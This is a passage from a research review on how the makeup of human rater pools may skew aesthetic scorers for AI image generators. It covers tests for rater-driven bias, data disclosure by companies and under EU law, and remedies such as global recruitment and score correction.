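They also tested whether age, gender, race, education or first language predicted when the old scores would be right. None was a significant predictor, and the whole regression, which also included the photographs' content and style, explained 2.3% of the variation. This is some evidence against a large demographic skew in AADB, at least among people connected with an American university. It isn't strong evidence against smaller skews, because a group effect too small to predict individual answers can still shift an average. The old scores can also fit two groups with opposite tastes equally badly, and accuracy alone wouldn't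 reveal that the groups differ.

The content of the images mattered more than the raters' demographics. The old scores were more reliable for pairs that included certain animals, such as a brown bear, and less reliable for pairs that included a rifle or a military uniform.

A test for rater-driven skew has to ask every group of raters the same question. AADB's workers rated images for their "aesthetic", while the new participants chose what they "enjoy", so the question changed along with the raters. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.27, but some of the disagreement may come from the wording, and some from noise, since a typical photograph appeared in only about three of the new comparisons.

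### Retraining on one group's ratings

All the tests so far can show that a scorer resembles a group, but not that the group's ratings made it so. For that, the auditor has to change the raters and leave everything else alone:

1. Choose images that both groups have rated, with the same instructions.
2. Train one scorer on group A's ratings and another on group B's, starting from the same encoder, with the same settings and the same number of ratings per image.
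3. Measure the skew in both, for example the gap between European and Persian miniatures or between matched portraits.
4. Shuffle the raters into two random pools of the same sizes, retrain, and measure the gap again. Repeat this many times.

The raters' group made a difference if the skew changes more between A and B than it does between most pairs of random pools.

The random pools are essential because any two groups of people differ. If personal taste has a standard deviation of 2 points, two random pools of 50 people will typically differ by about 0.4 points in their average rating of an image (2 × √(2/50)). A gap of 0.4 between a scorer trained on 50 American raters and one trained on 50 Chinese raters would therefore be no larger than expected by chance.

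Retraining a simple scorer takes very little compute. The LAION predictor is one weighted sum on top of a fixed encoder, so retraining it a thousand times is feasible. HPSv3 needs much more compute because its training adjusts a whole vision-language model. The test also fails if the groups rated different images. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so splitting them into groups would change the images as well as the raters.

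Two experiments come close to testing this. In the previous section's experiment with opposite labels, Cai and colleagues kept the pictures fixed and changed only which ones won, and the scorers' gender bias changed sharply. This establishes that labels can cause a skew, but the labels in the experiment were artificial.

Chen and colleagues compared demographic groups using real ratings. The rank correlation with a group's average ratings varied with which group they left out of training, from 0.486 to 0.835 for PARA and from 0.292 to 0.746 for LAPIS. The models did worst on groups such as photography experts and people with little schooling. Chen and colleagues conclude that these groups have the most distinct taste.

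They did not compare the groups with random groups of equal size, and group size could explain most of the range. Photography experts account for 2% of PARA's data. With about 25 ratings per photograph, that is one expert rating for every two photographs, so the experts' "average" is usually one person's opinion. In LAPIS, people with only primary education supplied 0.9% of the data, or about one rating for every five artworks.

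Chen and colleagues' own results show how much harder it is to predict one person than an average. The table compares a standard model's accuracy on averages and on individual ratings with the range between groups:

| Dataset | Average of all raters | Individual ratings | Easiest group | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | 0.875 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.486 |
| LAPIS | 0.806 | 0.384 | 0.746 | 0.292 |

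The same people supplied the training and test ratings in the first two columns, so the drop there doesn't reflect a difference between groups. It is still nearly as large as the drop between the easiest and hardest groups. The groups may still have some real difference in taste, and the way to find out would be to leave out random sets of people the same size as the groups.

### PAMELA: a scorer that takes the rater into account

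A developer can train one scorer that takes a description of the rater as an input, instead of training a separate scorer for each group. Changing the description then shows how the predicted score depends on the rater. Maerten and colleagues built their PAMELA scorer this way.

They generated 1,977 images in artistic styles and 3,100 photorealistic ones, on themes including fashion, food, architecture and cinema, and varied style and content separately. They used two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, so that obvious flaws would affect the ratings less. Their 205 raters gave 69,904 usable ratings.

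The scorer uses a frozen image encoder, SigLIP2, to turn the image and its prompt into numbers. A text encoder does the same for a description of the image and a written profile of the rater, with details such as age and gender. The scorer also learns a separate list of numbers for each training rater, to capture taste that the profile doesn't explain. A small network combines all of this into a predicted rating. For a new person, the scorer needs 15 images that the person has rated, which it uses to find the five training raters with the most similar taste. It then blends their lists.

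On people it had not seen in training, the scorer had these rank correlations with the ratings:

| Scorer | Individual ratings | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| ImageReward | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| LAION predictor | 0.15 | 0.15 |

PAMELA had the advantage of training on ratings from the same platform, of images from the same generators. Considering that, HPSv3 came surprisingly close.

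The harder test used pairs of images on which two people disagreed. A scorer that gives everyone the same scores always gets one of the two people right, so its accuracy is 50%. PAMELA correctly predicted 61.44% of about 71,700 such preferences for known users and 55.23% of 13,000 for new users. It picks up some personal taste, though not much for new ones. Part of the shortfall is probably noise, because many of the ratings differ only slightly. When Maerten and colleagues removed near-ties from the full set of pairs, overall accuracy rose to almost 80%.

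Leaving out the demographic profiles lowered the correlation for new users only slightly, from 0.498 to 0.490, averaged over PAMELA, PARA and LAPIS. Leaving out the personal lists raised it to 0.532. Maerten and colleagues suggest that the scorer relies more on demographics without the lists, which would mean that the 0.008 drop understates the profiles' value. They report no version without either, so it is equally possible that the blended lists were misleading.

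They also ran a user study. For six people from the training data, a language model rewrote 18 prompts over several rounds, keeping the versions whose images scored highest. Participants then made 7,650 comparisons without knowing how each image came about. The Elo ratings were:

| Images steered by | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the participant | 1065 |
| PAMELA, for someone else | 1038 |
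| nothing (original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, a general quality scorer | 922 |

The Elo formula implies that participants would choose an image steered for them over one steered for somebody else about 54% of the time, and the image from the original prompt over HPSv3's version about 58% of the time. Almost half of PAMELA's gain over the original prompt remained when it steered the image for the wrong person, so that part of the gain reflects shared rather than personal taste.

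### Do general scorers overfit young raters?

When Maerten and colleagues steered images for age groups instead of individuals, the images for younger users had more saturated colours. Steering with HPSv3 and Q-Align also produced saturated images. They infer from this that general scorers "overfit to the subjective tastes of specific, dominant annotator groups" in their training data.

The idea fits the makeup of HPSv3's annotation team, 89% of whom were aged 18 to 40. But Maerten and colleagues didn't analyse the raters behind HPSv3 or Q-Align, and their evidence has several gaps.

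They demonstrate the age effect with example images but don't report saturation measured across many prompts. To represent an age group, they averaged its members' personal lists and added the age profile. With only 205 raters, a few people with strong tastes could determine such an average. Demographics also add little to the scorer's accuracy, so the scorer may exaggerate a pattern that barely exists in the ratings.

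Over-saturation also has a simpler explanation. Earlier work found that optimising for HPS v2 produces over-saturated images. This can happen even if raters of every age mildly prefer rich colours, because the optimiser keeps increasing saturation well past the point people like. The low Elo ratings for HPSv3 and Q-Align fit this explanation as well as they fit a skew towards the young.

Two checks could distinguish between the explanations. The first is to compare the user study's results by age. If HPSv3 learned young people's taste, younger participants should have liked its images more than older ones did. The platform records age, but Maerten and colleagues do not report results by age group. The second is to retrain HPSv3 on its older annotators' judgements and see whether the saturation disappears. Until someone does either, the inference is a reasonable hypothesis that has not been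 tested directly.

### Reweighting to another population

Reweighting uses the existing ratings to estimate what a different mix of people would have produced. Each judgement gets the weight

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the judgements

The developer multiplies each judgement's term in the training loss by this weight and retrains the model. If the skew shrinks, the original mix of raters was partly responsible.

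HPSv3 illustrates the cost. At most 11% of its annotation team was over 40. Suppose that everyone made the same number of judgements and that half of the target population is over 40. Each older person's judgement would then get a weight of 4.5 and each younger person's a weight of 0.56, so one older annotator would count as much as eight younger ones. The usual formula for effective sample size is

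(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

By this formula, the reweighted data would be only as informative as about 39% of the original number of judgements. The loss is greater for smaller groups, and greater still if the developer reweights by age, country and education at once.

Reweighting cannot correct for groups that have no raters in the pool. It also works only if the older raters in the pool are typical of older people elsewhere. In an online contest or an AI-art community, participants over 60 may have more in common with the other participants than with the rest of their generation. A skew that remains after reweighting could therefore still come from how the developer recruited raters.

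### Tracing a score to particular raters

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. They do this without retraining. For a quantity f, such as the gap between a scorer's average scores for two kinds of image, the influence of judgement i is

influence(i) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The last factor, ∇ℓᵢ, is the direction in which judgement i pushes the model's weights. H measures how steeply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and ∇f measures how much the gap changes as they move. The summed influence of all the judgements made by one person or group estimates how much they contributed to the gap.

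Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on reward models for text. They took 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and altered 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. They then looked for labels that worsened the model's predictions on a small trusted set, in which the better answers were concise. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an altered label is scored as more suspect than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.80 for influence functions and about 0.6 for other statistical methods. For labels altered to favour flattery, influence functions reached 0.71.

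The method also worked on real labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons to be mislabelled, against 13 of 100 random ones.

Min and colleagues traced individual labels, not people or groups, and applying their method to taste in images raises new problems. A preference for muted colours isn't a labelling error, so the auditor needs a trusted set that represents a particular group's taste. Fifty examples were enough in their tests, but the AUC for length fell to 0.62 when the trusted set came from a different dataset. A few ratings of museum paintings might therefore be a poor guide to judgements of AI-generated portraits. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since their method took about 11 hours to process 100,000 comparisons.

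The estimate is also only accurate for small changes. Fifty people may have set about 30% of the LAION predictor's training targets, so removing them all would be a large change. A rater's influence also grows with the number of images they rated, so the most influential rater may have ordinary taste. A rater-driven skew is defined by what would change if other people rated the same images, not by what would change if one person's ratings were removed.

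For a linear scorer like the LAION predictor there is a neater solution. With least-squares fitting, the score of any image x is a weighted sum of the training targets:

s(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) × ȳᵢ

The weights aᵢ(x) depend on the encoder and the training images, but not on the ratings. If image i had only one rating, replacing it with one from a person who rated the image two points lower would reduce the score of x by 2aᵢ(x). An auditor could therefore have new people rate a sample of the Simulacra images and calculate how the predictor's scores would change. The result would be approximate, because Schuhmann's training procedure may have stopped short of the exact least-squares solution.

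### Was the skew there before the ratings?

A scorer can inherit a skew from its encoder, so comparing the two helps show whether the raters are needed to explain it. A skew that appears only after training could have come from the images or prompts instead of the raters. The raters may also have reinforced a skew that the encoder already had. The comparison is hard to make because an encoder on its own produces a list of numbers, not an aesthetic score.

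*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) and similar works avoid this problem by training a small model to predict human ratings from the encoder's numbers. In the 2024 work, CLIP's image features accounted for about 82% of the explainable variation in ratings. *Projecting Beauty* (2026), in its review of earlier research, describes similar success with encoders that learned from images without captions or human labels. These results show that encoders carry the information people use to judge images, but not that encoders have a preference of their own, because human ratings still determined which features counted as good.

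General vision-language models can give scores without such training. Jadhav and colleagues asked six of them to rate PARA's photographs from 1 to 10 and averaged the results. The rank correlation with the human averages was 0.835, compared with 0.620 for the LAION predictor. Some of the models may have seen PARA in training, but the correlation rose to 0.845 without the model that showed the clearest sign of this.

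This weakens any argument based on resemblance alone. A scorer can agree best with young graduates without having learned from their ratings.

Training on ratings does make a difference, however. In *XPASS-Vis*, models trained on the Japanese and Chinese raters' judgements reached a correlation of up to 0.706, while the best general model without such training, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.591. *XPASS-Vis* attributes the gap partly to the trained models learning the raters' tendencies, but it tested only one way of prompting the general models.

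The best evidence that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining comes from models that score text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, and those built on Llama to words about achievement and freedom. One developer had used the same preference data to train a model from each family, yet one model's top answers were variations of "Love" and the other's were variations of "Freedom".

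Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models before any preference training. They also trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference proved durable. Nobody knows whether image encoders pass on aesthetic preferences as strongly, but the experiment is easy to adapt. An auditor would train four scorers on the same images, combining two encoders with two rater pools. In an invented example, the score gap between two styles might be:

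| | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater pool A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rater pool B | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Here, changing the raters reduces the gap by 0.4 with either encoder, and changing the encoder reduces it by 0.3 with either rater pool. If changing the raters had a large effect with one encoder and none with the other, how much of the skew the raters caused would depend on the encoder.

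## What does undisclosed rater data keep auditors from finding out?

An auditor who can run a scorer can measure how much lower it scores one kind of picture than another. Without records of the raters or the images they saw, the auditor can't tell whether one group's taste caused the gap. More testing of the finished model doesn't help, because different rater pools can produce the same scores. These records are incomplete even for open scorers, and most large AI companies publish little about the people who label their data.

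### Two rater pools, one score

Suppose raters choose image x over image y 58% of the time. In one possible pool, everyone has the same taste. In another, group A likes x and group B strongly prefers y:

| | Same taste | Different tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (80% of choices) picks x | 58% | 70% |
| Group B (20% of choices) picks x | 58% | 10% |
| Pooled rate | 58% | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58% |
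| Score of x minus score of y | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Score gap if each group made half the choices | +0.32 | −0.41 |

A scorer trained on either pool learns the same gap, although a more even mix of raters would reverse the ranking in one pool but not in the other. Collecting more choices only makes the estimate of the 58% more precise. Asking several people about the same pair doesn't distinguish the pools either, because two randomly chosen raters agree 51% of the time in both.

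Rater IDs do help, because they show which choices came from the same person. Suppose each rater also judges a second pair that contrasts the same two styles. The chance that a person favours the same style both times is:

- same taste: 0.58² + 0.42² = 51%
- different tastes: 0.8 × (0.7² + 0.3²) + 0.2 × (0.1² + 0.9²) = 63%

A few hundred such repeats would be enough to tell the pools apart. They would show that people have different lasting tastes, but the auditor would need group labels to find out whether those tastes vary with country, age or training.

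An auditor who knows only the size of each group can't work out what each group preferred. Suppose a developer discloses that A made 80% of the choices and B made 20%, but not what each group chose. B might never have picked x, in which case A picked it 72.5% of the time, or B might always have picked x, in which case A picked it 47.5% of the time. If the groups had equal shares, the pooled rate could be anywhere from 36% to 74%, so the auditor couldn't tell which image would win. HPSv3's figures on gender and age have this limitation.

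### What each missing record hides

| Missing record | What auditors can't find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rater IDs | whether a few people made most of the judgements | 50 people gave 87% of the Simulacra ratings, which the total number of ratings would not reveal |
| Group labels | whose taste the scores follow | Pick-a-Pic has user IDs but no countries or ages |
| Instructions | whether the choices reflect the raters' taste or the question | people rank faces differently when asked about "quality" and about "aesthetic preference" |
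| Images shown | whether raters disliked a style or only saw poor examples of it | SongEval's low scores for jazz may come from badly generated jazz songs |

The images and instructions may be the most useful of these. With them, auditors can test for a skew caused by the raters, even if they know nothing about the original ones, by recruiting people from known groups, collecting new ratings and retraining the scorer. They can't do this with a detailed table of raters but no images. But auditors can't learn from new ratings what the original groups contributed, and tastes may have changed since the original ratings, which in AVA date from 2002 to 2012.

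### How researchers traced the LAION predictor

Taylor and colleagues could measure the LAION predictor's preferences by running it on images, but to find out where those preferences came from, they had to study how it was made. They used trace ethnography, a method Geiger and Ribes proposed in 2011. With this method, researchers reconstruct what people did from the records they left behind, rather than through the long observation and interviews usual in ethnography. Geiger and Ribes used Wikipedia's edit history to reconstruct how editors blocked a vandal.

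LAION's announcement linked to two of the predictor's three datasets, AVA and Simulacra, so they were easy to find. It did not link to the third, LAION-Logos, and a web search for that name found only pages that referred back to the announcement. The researchers then searched LAION's public Discord server and found a ten-minute video that Schuhmann had posted in 2022. The video was unlisted, so it would not have appeared in YouTube or web searches.

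In the video, Schuhmann said that the logo ratings were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. They are listed under a different name with a one-sentence description, and had only 40 downloads in the month before the researchers looked. Taylor and colleagues call the dataset "de facto private", although anyone with the address could have downloaded it.

Schuhmann also asked volunteers to redo his preparation of the training data because he could no longer find what he called his "ugly code". The missing code could show which of the two logo scores he used and whether he left in the unexplained scores of −1. An auditor might be able to narrow down the answers by training the predictor each way and comparing the results with the released version, but only because the data and the model are public.

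Trace ethnography depends on what people happened to record. Taylor and colleagues could not find out why Schuhmann chose these three datasets, or what LAION's members think of the predictor's wide use. Records can also be wrong, as was the number of logos in LAION's announcement. Interviews might fill some of the gaps. But long-term observation inside an organisation usually requires its permission, and the researchers warn that the need to keep that access can limit criticism.

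The method also raises a question of consent, since someone who posts an unlisted video may not expect researchers to study it. Taylor and colleagues justify using it by pointing to LAION's support for data scraping and its refusal to remove artists' work from its datasets. That bears on whether LAION can fairly complain but doesn't establish that Schuhmann consented.

For a closed model, outsiders would not have access to most of these sources. The equivalent discussions take place in private chats, and the details of the raters may be in a contract with an annotation company. Outsiders can often run only the finished generator, not the scorer behind it. If the generator's pictures favour one style, the cause could be the web images it was trained on, an aesthetic filter, fine-tuning or a hidden step that rewrites prompts. Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether the developer used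 an aesthetic scorer.

### What companies disclose

Stability AI used to name its data sources, including LAION's datasets for the early versions of Stable Diffusion. The model card (a short public description) for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which Taylor and colleagues quote, mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". "Filtered" could refer to an aesthetic scorer, a check for illegal images or both. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such vagueness may be a response to increased scrutiny of LAION and AI developers, who have also faced copyright lawsuits.

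Private scorers widen the gap in public knowledge because auditors can't run their own test images through them. The internal scorer described in *WeLM-Image* rates a pool of 600 million images, so the preferences it learned can affect a generator's training on a large scale.

The broadest survey of disclosure covers AI companies in general. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve of these are about how a company acquires data, and three of the twelve are about data that people create or label for it:

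- who supplies the data
- what instructions the workers get
- how much they earn, where they live and what protections they have

On average, companies met 31% of the twelve indicators. IBM met all of them, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, though part of the fall may come from stricter indicators and a different set of companies. Some companies did become more secretive. Meta, for example, stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most companies stayed opaque from one edition to the next.

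A company can meet all three labour indicators and still tell an auditor little about its raters. It has to name only the countries where at least 25% of the workers live. If 80% of its raters lived in the United States and 20% in India, it could leave out India. It doesn't have to give the workers' age, gender or artistic training, or each group's share of the judgements. It can even earn the point for pay, location and protections by saying it doesn't know them.

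The index also contains little information about image generators. Midjourney's model is the only image generator among the 13 models scored, because the index covers one flagship model per company. Stability AI did not respond to the invitation to take part, and Adobe declined. The *Midjourney Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs the index, records no information on any of the three labour indicators. The index team compiled that report from public sources and may have missed something, but the team gave Midjourney a chance to correct the draft.

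When one company doesn't disclose who its raters are, that can also limit audits of other companies' scorers. About 10% of HPSv3's training pairs come from choices by Midjourney's users. Even if the HPSv3 paper fully described its own annotators, auditors still wouldn't know the make-up of this group.

### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are, so that they can protect cultural diversity and prevent discrimination. But the form has no question about who the raters were.

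What a company must disclose depends on how it used the ratings:

| Use | What the form requires |
|---|---|
| Ratings that the company commissioned | a "narrative description" of the source and the data |
| A public preference dataset | its name if it is large, otherwise a general description |
| A scorer that guides fine-tuning | arguably, a general description of the scorer's training data, in some cases |
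| A scorer that filters images | at most, the general approach to selecting from large public datasets |

A brief statement that paid annotators compared images might be enough for the first row. In the second row, a dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for training. If a company trained on a public preference dataset of one million images and 600 million other public images, the preference dataset would make up less than 0.2% of the total, so the company wouldn't have to name it.

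The third row depends on interpretation. The form treats AI feedback in reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data, and a scorer's ratings could fit that description. If they do, the company must describe the scorer's training data, but only if it knows what they were and only as far as others need the information to exercise their rights. The form's definition of synthetic data excludes AI models that only clean data. A company that uses the same scorer for filtering and fine-tuning might therefore have to describe the scorer's data only because of the fine-tuning.

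The form also covers "national/regional or demographic specificities" of the training data, but only where the information is relevant and readily available. A company that never surveyed its raters would have nothing to report.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively for published summaries and found only five by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. The number may have risen since the EU began enforcing the requirement to publish them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

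Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also keep more detailed documentation, for which the code provides a Model Documentation Form. But Wan and colleagues point out that the code only encourages companies to consider publishing it. Outside auditors therefore can't count on seeing any rater information it contains.

### Reasons to withhold rater data

Detailed rater records can identify people even without their names. The PAMELA dataset lists the age, gender and nationality of its 205 raters. Sorting them into five age bands, two genders and 20 nationalities would give 200 possible combinations, so many raters would be the only person with theirs. Raters' choices can also identify them, because 20 choices between pairs can turn out in more than a million ways. Someone who saw a few of a person's votes in a public chat might be able to find the rest.

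The danger of re-identifying people from anonymized data is well known in computer science. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the doctoral research of Arvind Narayanan, one of the index's advisers, demonstrated "the fundamental limits of de-identification". Re-identification could especially harm users of image generators, since their prompts and choices may reveal sexual interests.

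Anthropic told the index team that information on 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. The Commission accepts that companies may keep the exact details of their data curation and model training confidential. Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold rater instructions, which a competitor could copy, than to withhold raters' ages and countries. Yet ImageReward and HPSv3 have both published rater instructions.

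IBM has disclosed a lot about its data and stayed in business. But it sells its language models to other companies, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers may want assurances about training data. A company that sells pictures to consumers may have less to gain from disclosure.

**Manipulation.** Another reason Google gave the index team for withholding information about training data is that it could help people poison the data by planting harmful examples. With scorers, the risk is greatest when anyone can vote. If a company revealed that it was about to train a scorer on votes from a particular website, people could vote there in bulk for a style or a product. This is a reason to delay disclosure only until the dataset is finished, since nobody can add votes after that. The correct answers to an entry test like HPSv3's are different because applicants could copy them for as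 long as the test is in use.

Disclosure can also hurt a developer's reputation. Pressman warned that Simulacra's raters were mostly Western AI enthusiasts. Critics have quoted his warning ever since, but they say less about datasets whose developers disclosed nothing. Comparing scorers by their published rater data may therefore make the best-documented pool look the most biased.

### Partial disclosure

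A developer could publish a table with each group's share of the judgements and how often it chose each kind of image. In the example at the start of this section, the four numbers 80%, 70%, 20% and 10% would be enough to answer the question without revealing anyone's identity. The table should also give the number of people in each group, because a rate based on three people is weak evidence of a country's preferences.

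People in small groups are easier to identify from published data, so statisticians often hide the figures for groups below a minimum size. If the minimum were ten people, a group would have to make up about 18% of HPS v2's 57 raters to appear in the table. The rule would hide the minorities that auditors of cultural bias most need to examine. Larger rater pools would reduce this conflict between protecting privacy and informing auditors.

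With controlled access, approved auditors study individual records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only summary results. Auditors could also write the analysis code and have the company run it, but they would then have to trust that the company used the right data. Controlled access seems rare. Wan and colleagues gave a point to companies that named an independent organisation with direct access to their training data, and their scores imply that at most two of the 13 companies earned it (IBM and possibly Writer).

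Standard documentation would make rater pools easier to compare. The LAION predictor's three sources vary from having an academic paper (AVA) to having a single sentence (LAION-Logos). But voluntary standards have a poor record. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a survey of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card. Recording raters' countries, instructions and shares of the work during collection is also much easier than reconstructing them years later, when the volunteers may have left and the code may be lost.

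## What reduces the skew, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce some skews, but mainly those already identified and measured. A simple correction removes most of the link between facial attractiveness and the scores of four reward models. Small scorers built for particular communities agree better with those communities' representatives than most standard metrics do. Recruiting raters around the world is practical, but there is little evidence yet on how much it changes a scorer.

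| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit in more countries | the mix of tastes in the average | a ranking of four generators by a global pool | few votes per country on each image |
| Reword the question | what raters judge | an experiment with 47 people | less information about taste |
| Correct the finished score | its link with one attribute | tests on 50,000 generated faces | a second model, with its own biases |
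| Train a scorer per community | whose judgement the score follows | three disability communities | months of work for each community |
| Measure named properties | what the number claims to mean | an argument, not a test | no automatic winner |

### Votes from 145 countries

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's company, Rapidata, collected more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries (*Finding the Subjective Truth*, 2024). The voters used mobile apps, in their own languages, to compare pictures from four image generators. They answered separate questions about which picture they preferred, which looked more plausible and which better matched the caption. The average person cast about 15 votes, compared with about 14,000 for each of HPS v2's raters.

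Rapidata's quality checks were also less likely to select for taste. HPSv3's applicants had to agree with professional artists, whereas Rapidata's voters had to pass simple tasks with obvious answers and wait five seconds if they answered too fast. These checks catch careless voters without testing whether their preferences match those of experts.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen call the benchmark "truly representative", which goes too far. They compare the voters with the world's population only by continent, and a pool can match a continent's share while coming mostly from a few of its countries. Even by continent, Africa had too many voters, and Asia and North America had too few. The voters were also fairly young, and many didn't state a gender or chose a category other than man or woman.

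The researchers pooled all the votes into one Bradley-Terry ranking and did not train a scorer on them. For preference, DALL-E 3 scored 24.17 and Midjourney 23.98, so DALL-E 3 would win 50.2% of comparisons between the two. If 10% of the votes had come from people who chose DALL-E 3 five percentage points less often, Midjourney would have been ahead.

A developer could test the effect of recruitment by training one scorer on votes from one region and another on votes from elsewhere. This is harder than the total suggests, because each pair of pictures got only 26 votes, so at least 119 of the 145 countries had no vote on any given pair. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, split the voters on each of 898 of these pairs into two halves. The halves' majorities agreed on only 67.3% of the pairs, and smaller national groups would agree less reliably. The prompts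 also came from existing research benchmarks, with subjects such as a yellow giraffe and a pizza, and even a global pool of voters can't reveal a preference about Persian miniatures if they never see any.

### Why a balanced pool still has one taste

Even a perfectly balanced pool produces one score per image. Suppose two equally large groups rate three versions of a picture:

| Version | Group A | Group B | Average |
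|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid colours | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Muted colours | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| In between | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A scorer trained on the averages ranks the in-between version first, although each group likes another version much more. An aesthetic filter set at 6.5 would keep only that in-between version. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would not change this. Guo and colleagues cite the developers of Flux Krea, an image generator tuned to its own team's taste, who similarly argue that averaging people's preferences produces compromises that satisfy nobody.

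"Balanced" can also mean different things. Counting each person in the world equally gives a culture with eight million members about 0.1% of the weight, while counting each country equally gives Iceland as much influence as India. Either weighting can be applied statistically, but the choice of which is fair can't be settled that way.

Reweighting an existing pool has the same limit, and it may hardly affect the ranking if groups differ mainly in how generously they score. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tested this in LAPIS, the dataset of rated paintings, by comparing raters with different levels of interest in art. They randomly split each group's raters in half for each painting, then subtracted the average gap between groups. The remaining differences in one half had no relation to those in the other (−0.003). Changing the share of art enthusiasts would therefore mostly raise or lower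 all the scores together. A small group-by-image effect could still exist, because each half-group had only a few raters per painting. Maerten and colleagues also found that novices marked abstract works down more than experts did.

### Rewording the question

Changing the instructions is cheaper than changing the raters. Mannering and colleagues found that asking people about fidelity reduces their bias towards attractive faces but doesn't remove it. People who spent longer on the survey also seemed less biased, though this could be due to chance.

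Mannering and colleagues think the rating procedure, as well as the wording, may explain ImageReward's weaker link with attractiveness. Xu and colleagues report that raters first scored each picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures. This may slow raters down and direct their attention to the picture rather than the face. Mannering and colleagues suggest testing different wordings, time limits and separate ratings for each quality. Rapidata's procedure is designed for speed, and a session of up to three preference comparisons takes 12.5 seconds on average.

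The drawback of asking raters about fidelity is that their answers contain less information about taste. That suits a developer who wants to detect malformed hands, but not one who wants to know which of two well-made pictures people enjoy more. Rewording the question also cannot reveal the tastes of people outside the rater pool.

Developers also decide which answers to keep. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's developers trained only on pairs for which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filter removes careless answers, but also honest disagreement, where unconventional tastes would appear. Keeping the contested pairs would preserve those tastes but also add noise.

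### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also corrected scorers that developers had already trained. Their aim was for a score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. They trained a separate model to predict a face's attractiveness, A, and adjusted the original score S:

adjusted score Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

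The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when the two are statistically independent. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In an invented example with β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 1, a face with a predicted attractiveness of 0.9 loses 0.8 points, and a face at 0.2 gains 0.6.

They tried this on 10,000 faces from each of five generators, using 1,000 to fit the correction and 9,000 to test it. The correlation between score and predicted attractiveness, averaged over the five generators, fell as follows:

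| Scorer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| HPSv3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| MPS | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The method needs very little computation and no new ratings. However, Mannering and colleagues made the correction and measured its success with the same attractiveness model, which reflects particular annotators' judgements. A face that another group finds attractive could keep its advantage, while a face that only the original annotators admired would lose points for no good reason. They also don't report whether the adjusted scores predict people's choices as well as the original scores did. If a generator draws attractive faces with fewer flaws, the correction removes some points that those pictures deserved.

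As tested, the correction would not remove the skew from a leaderboard that ranks generators by average score. Mannering and colleagues fitted it separately for each generator. Adding a constant to every score leaves the mutual information unchanged, so the best β₁ is the one that keeps the average score the same. A generator that draws more attractive faces than the others would therefore keep its lead. Fitting one correction to all the generators together would address this. The version they tested is better suited to choosing among one generator's pictures, as in best-of-n selection.

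The approach could work for any attribute that a model can measure, such as skin tone, but only if someone has already identified the skew.

### A scorer for each community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) instead trains a separate scorer on each community's judgements. The researchers worked with three non-profit organisations representing people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and people with dwarfism in the United States. The scorers measure "preferred representation", or how a community wants to appear in pictures, which is broader than beauty. For example, the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of blind students in school and at work, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless.

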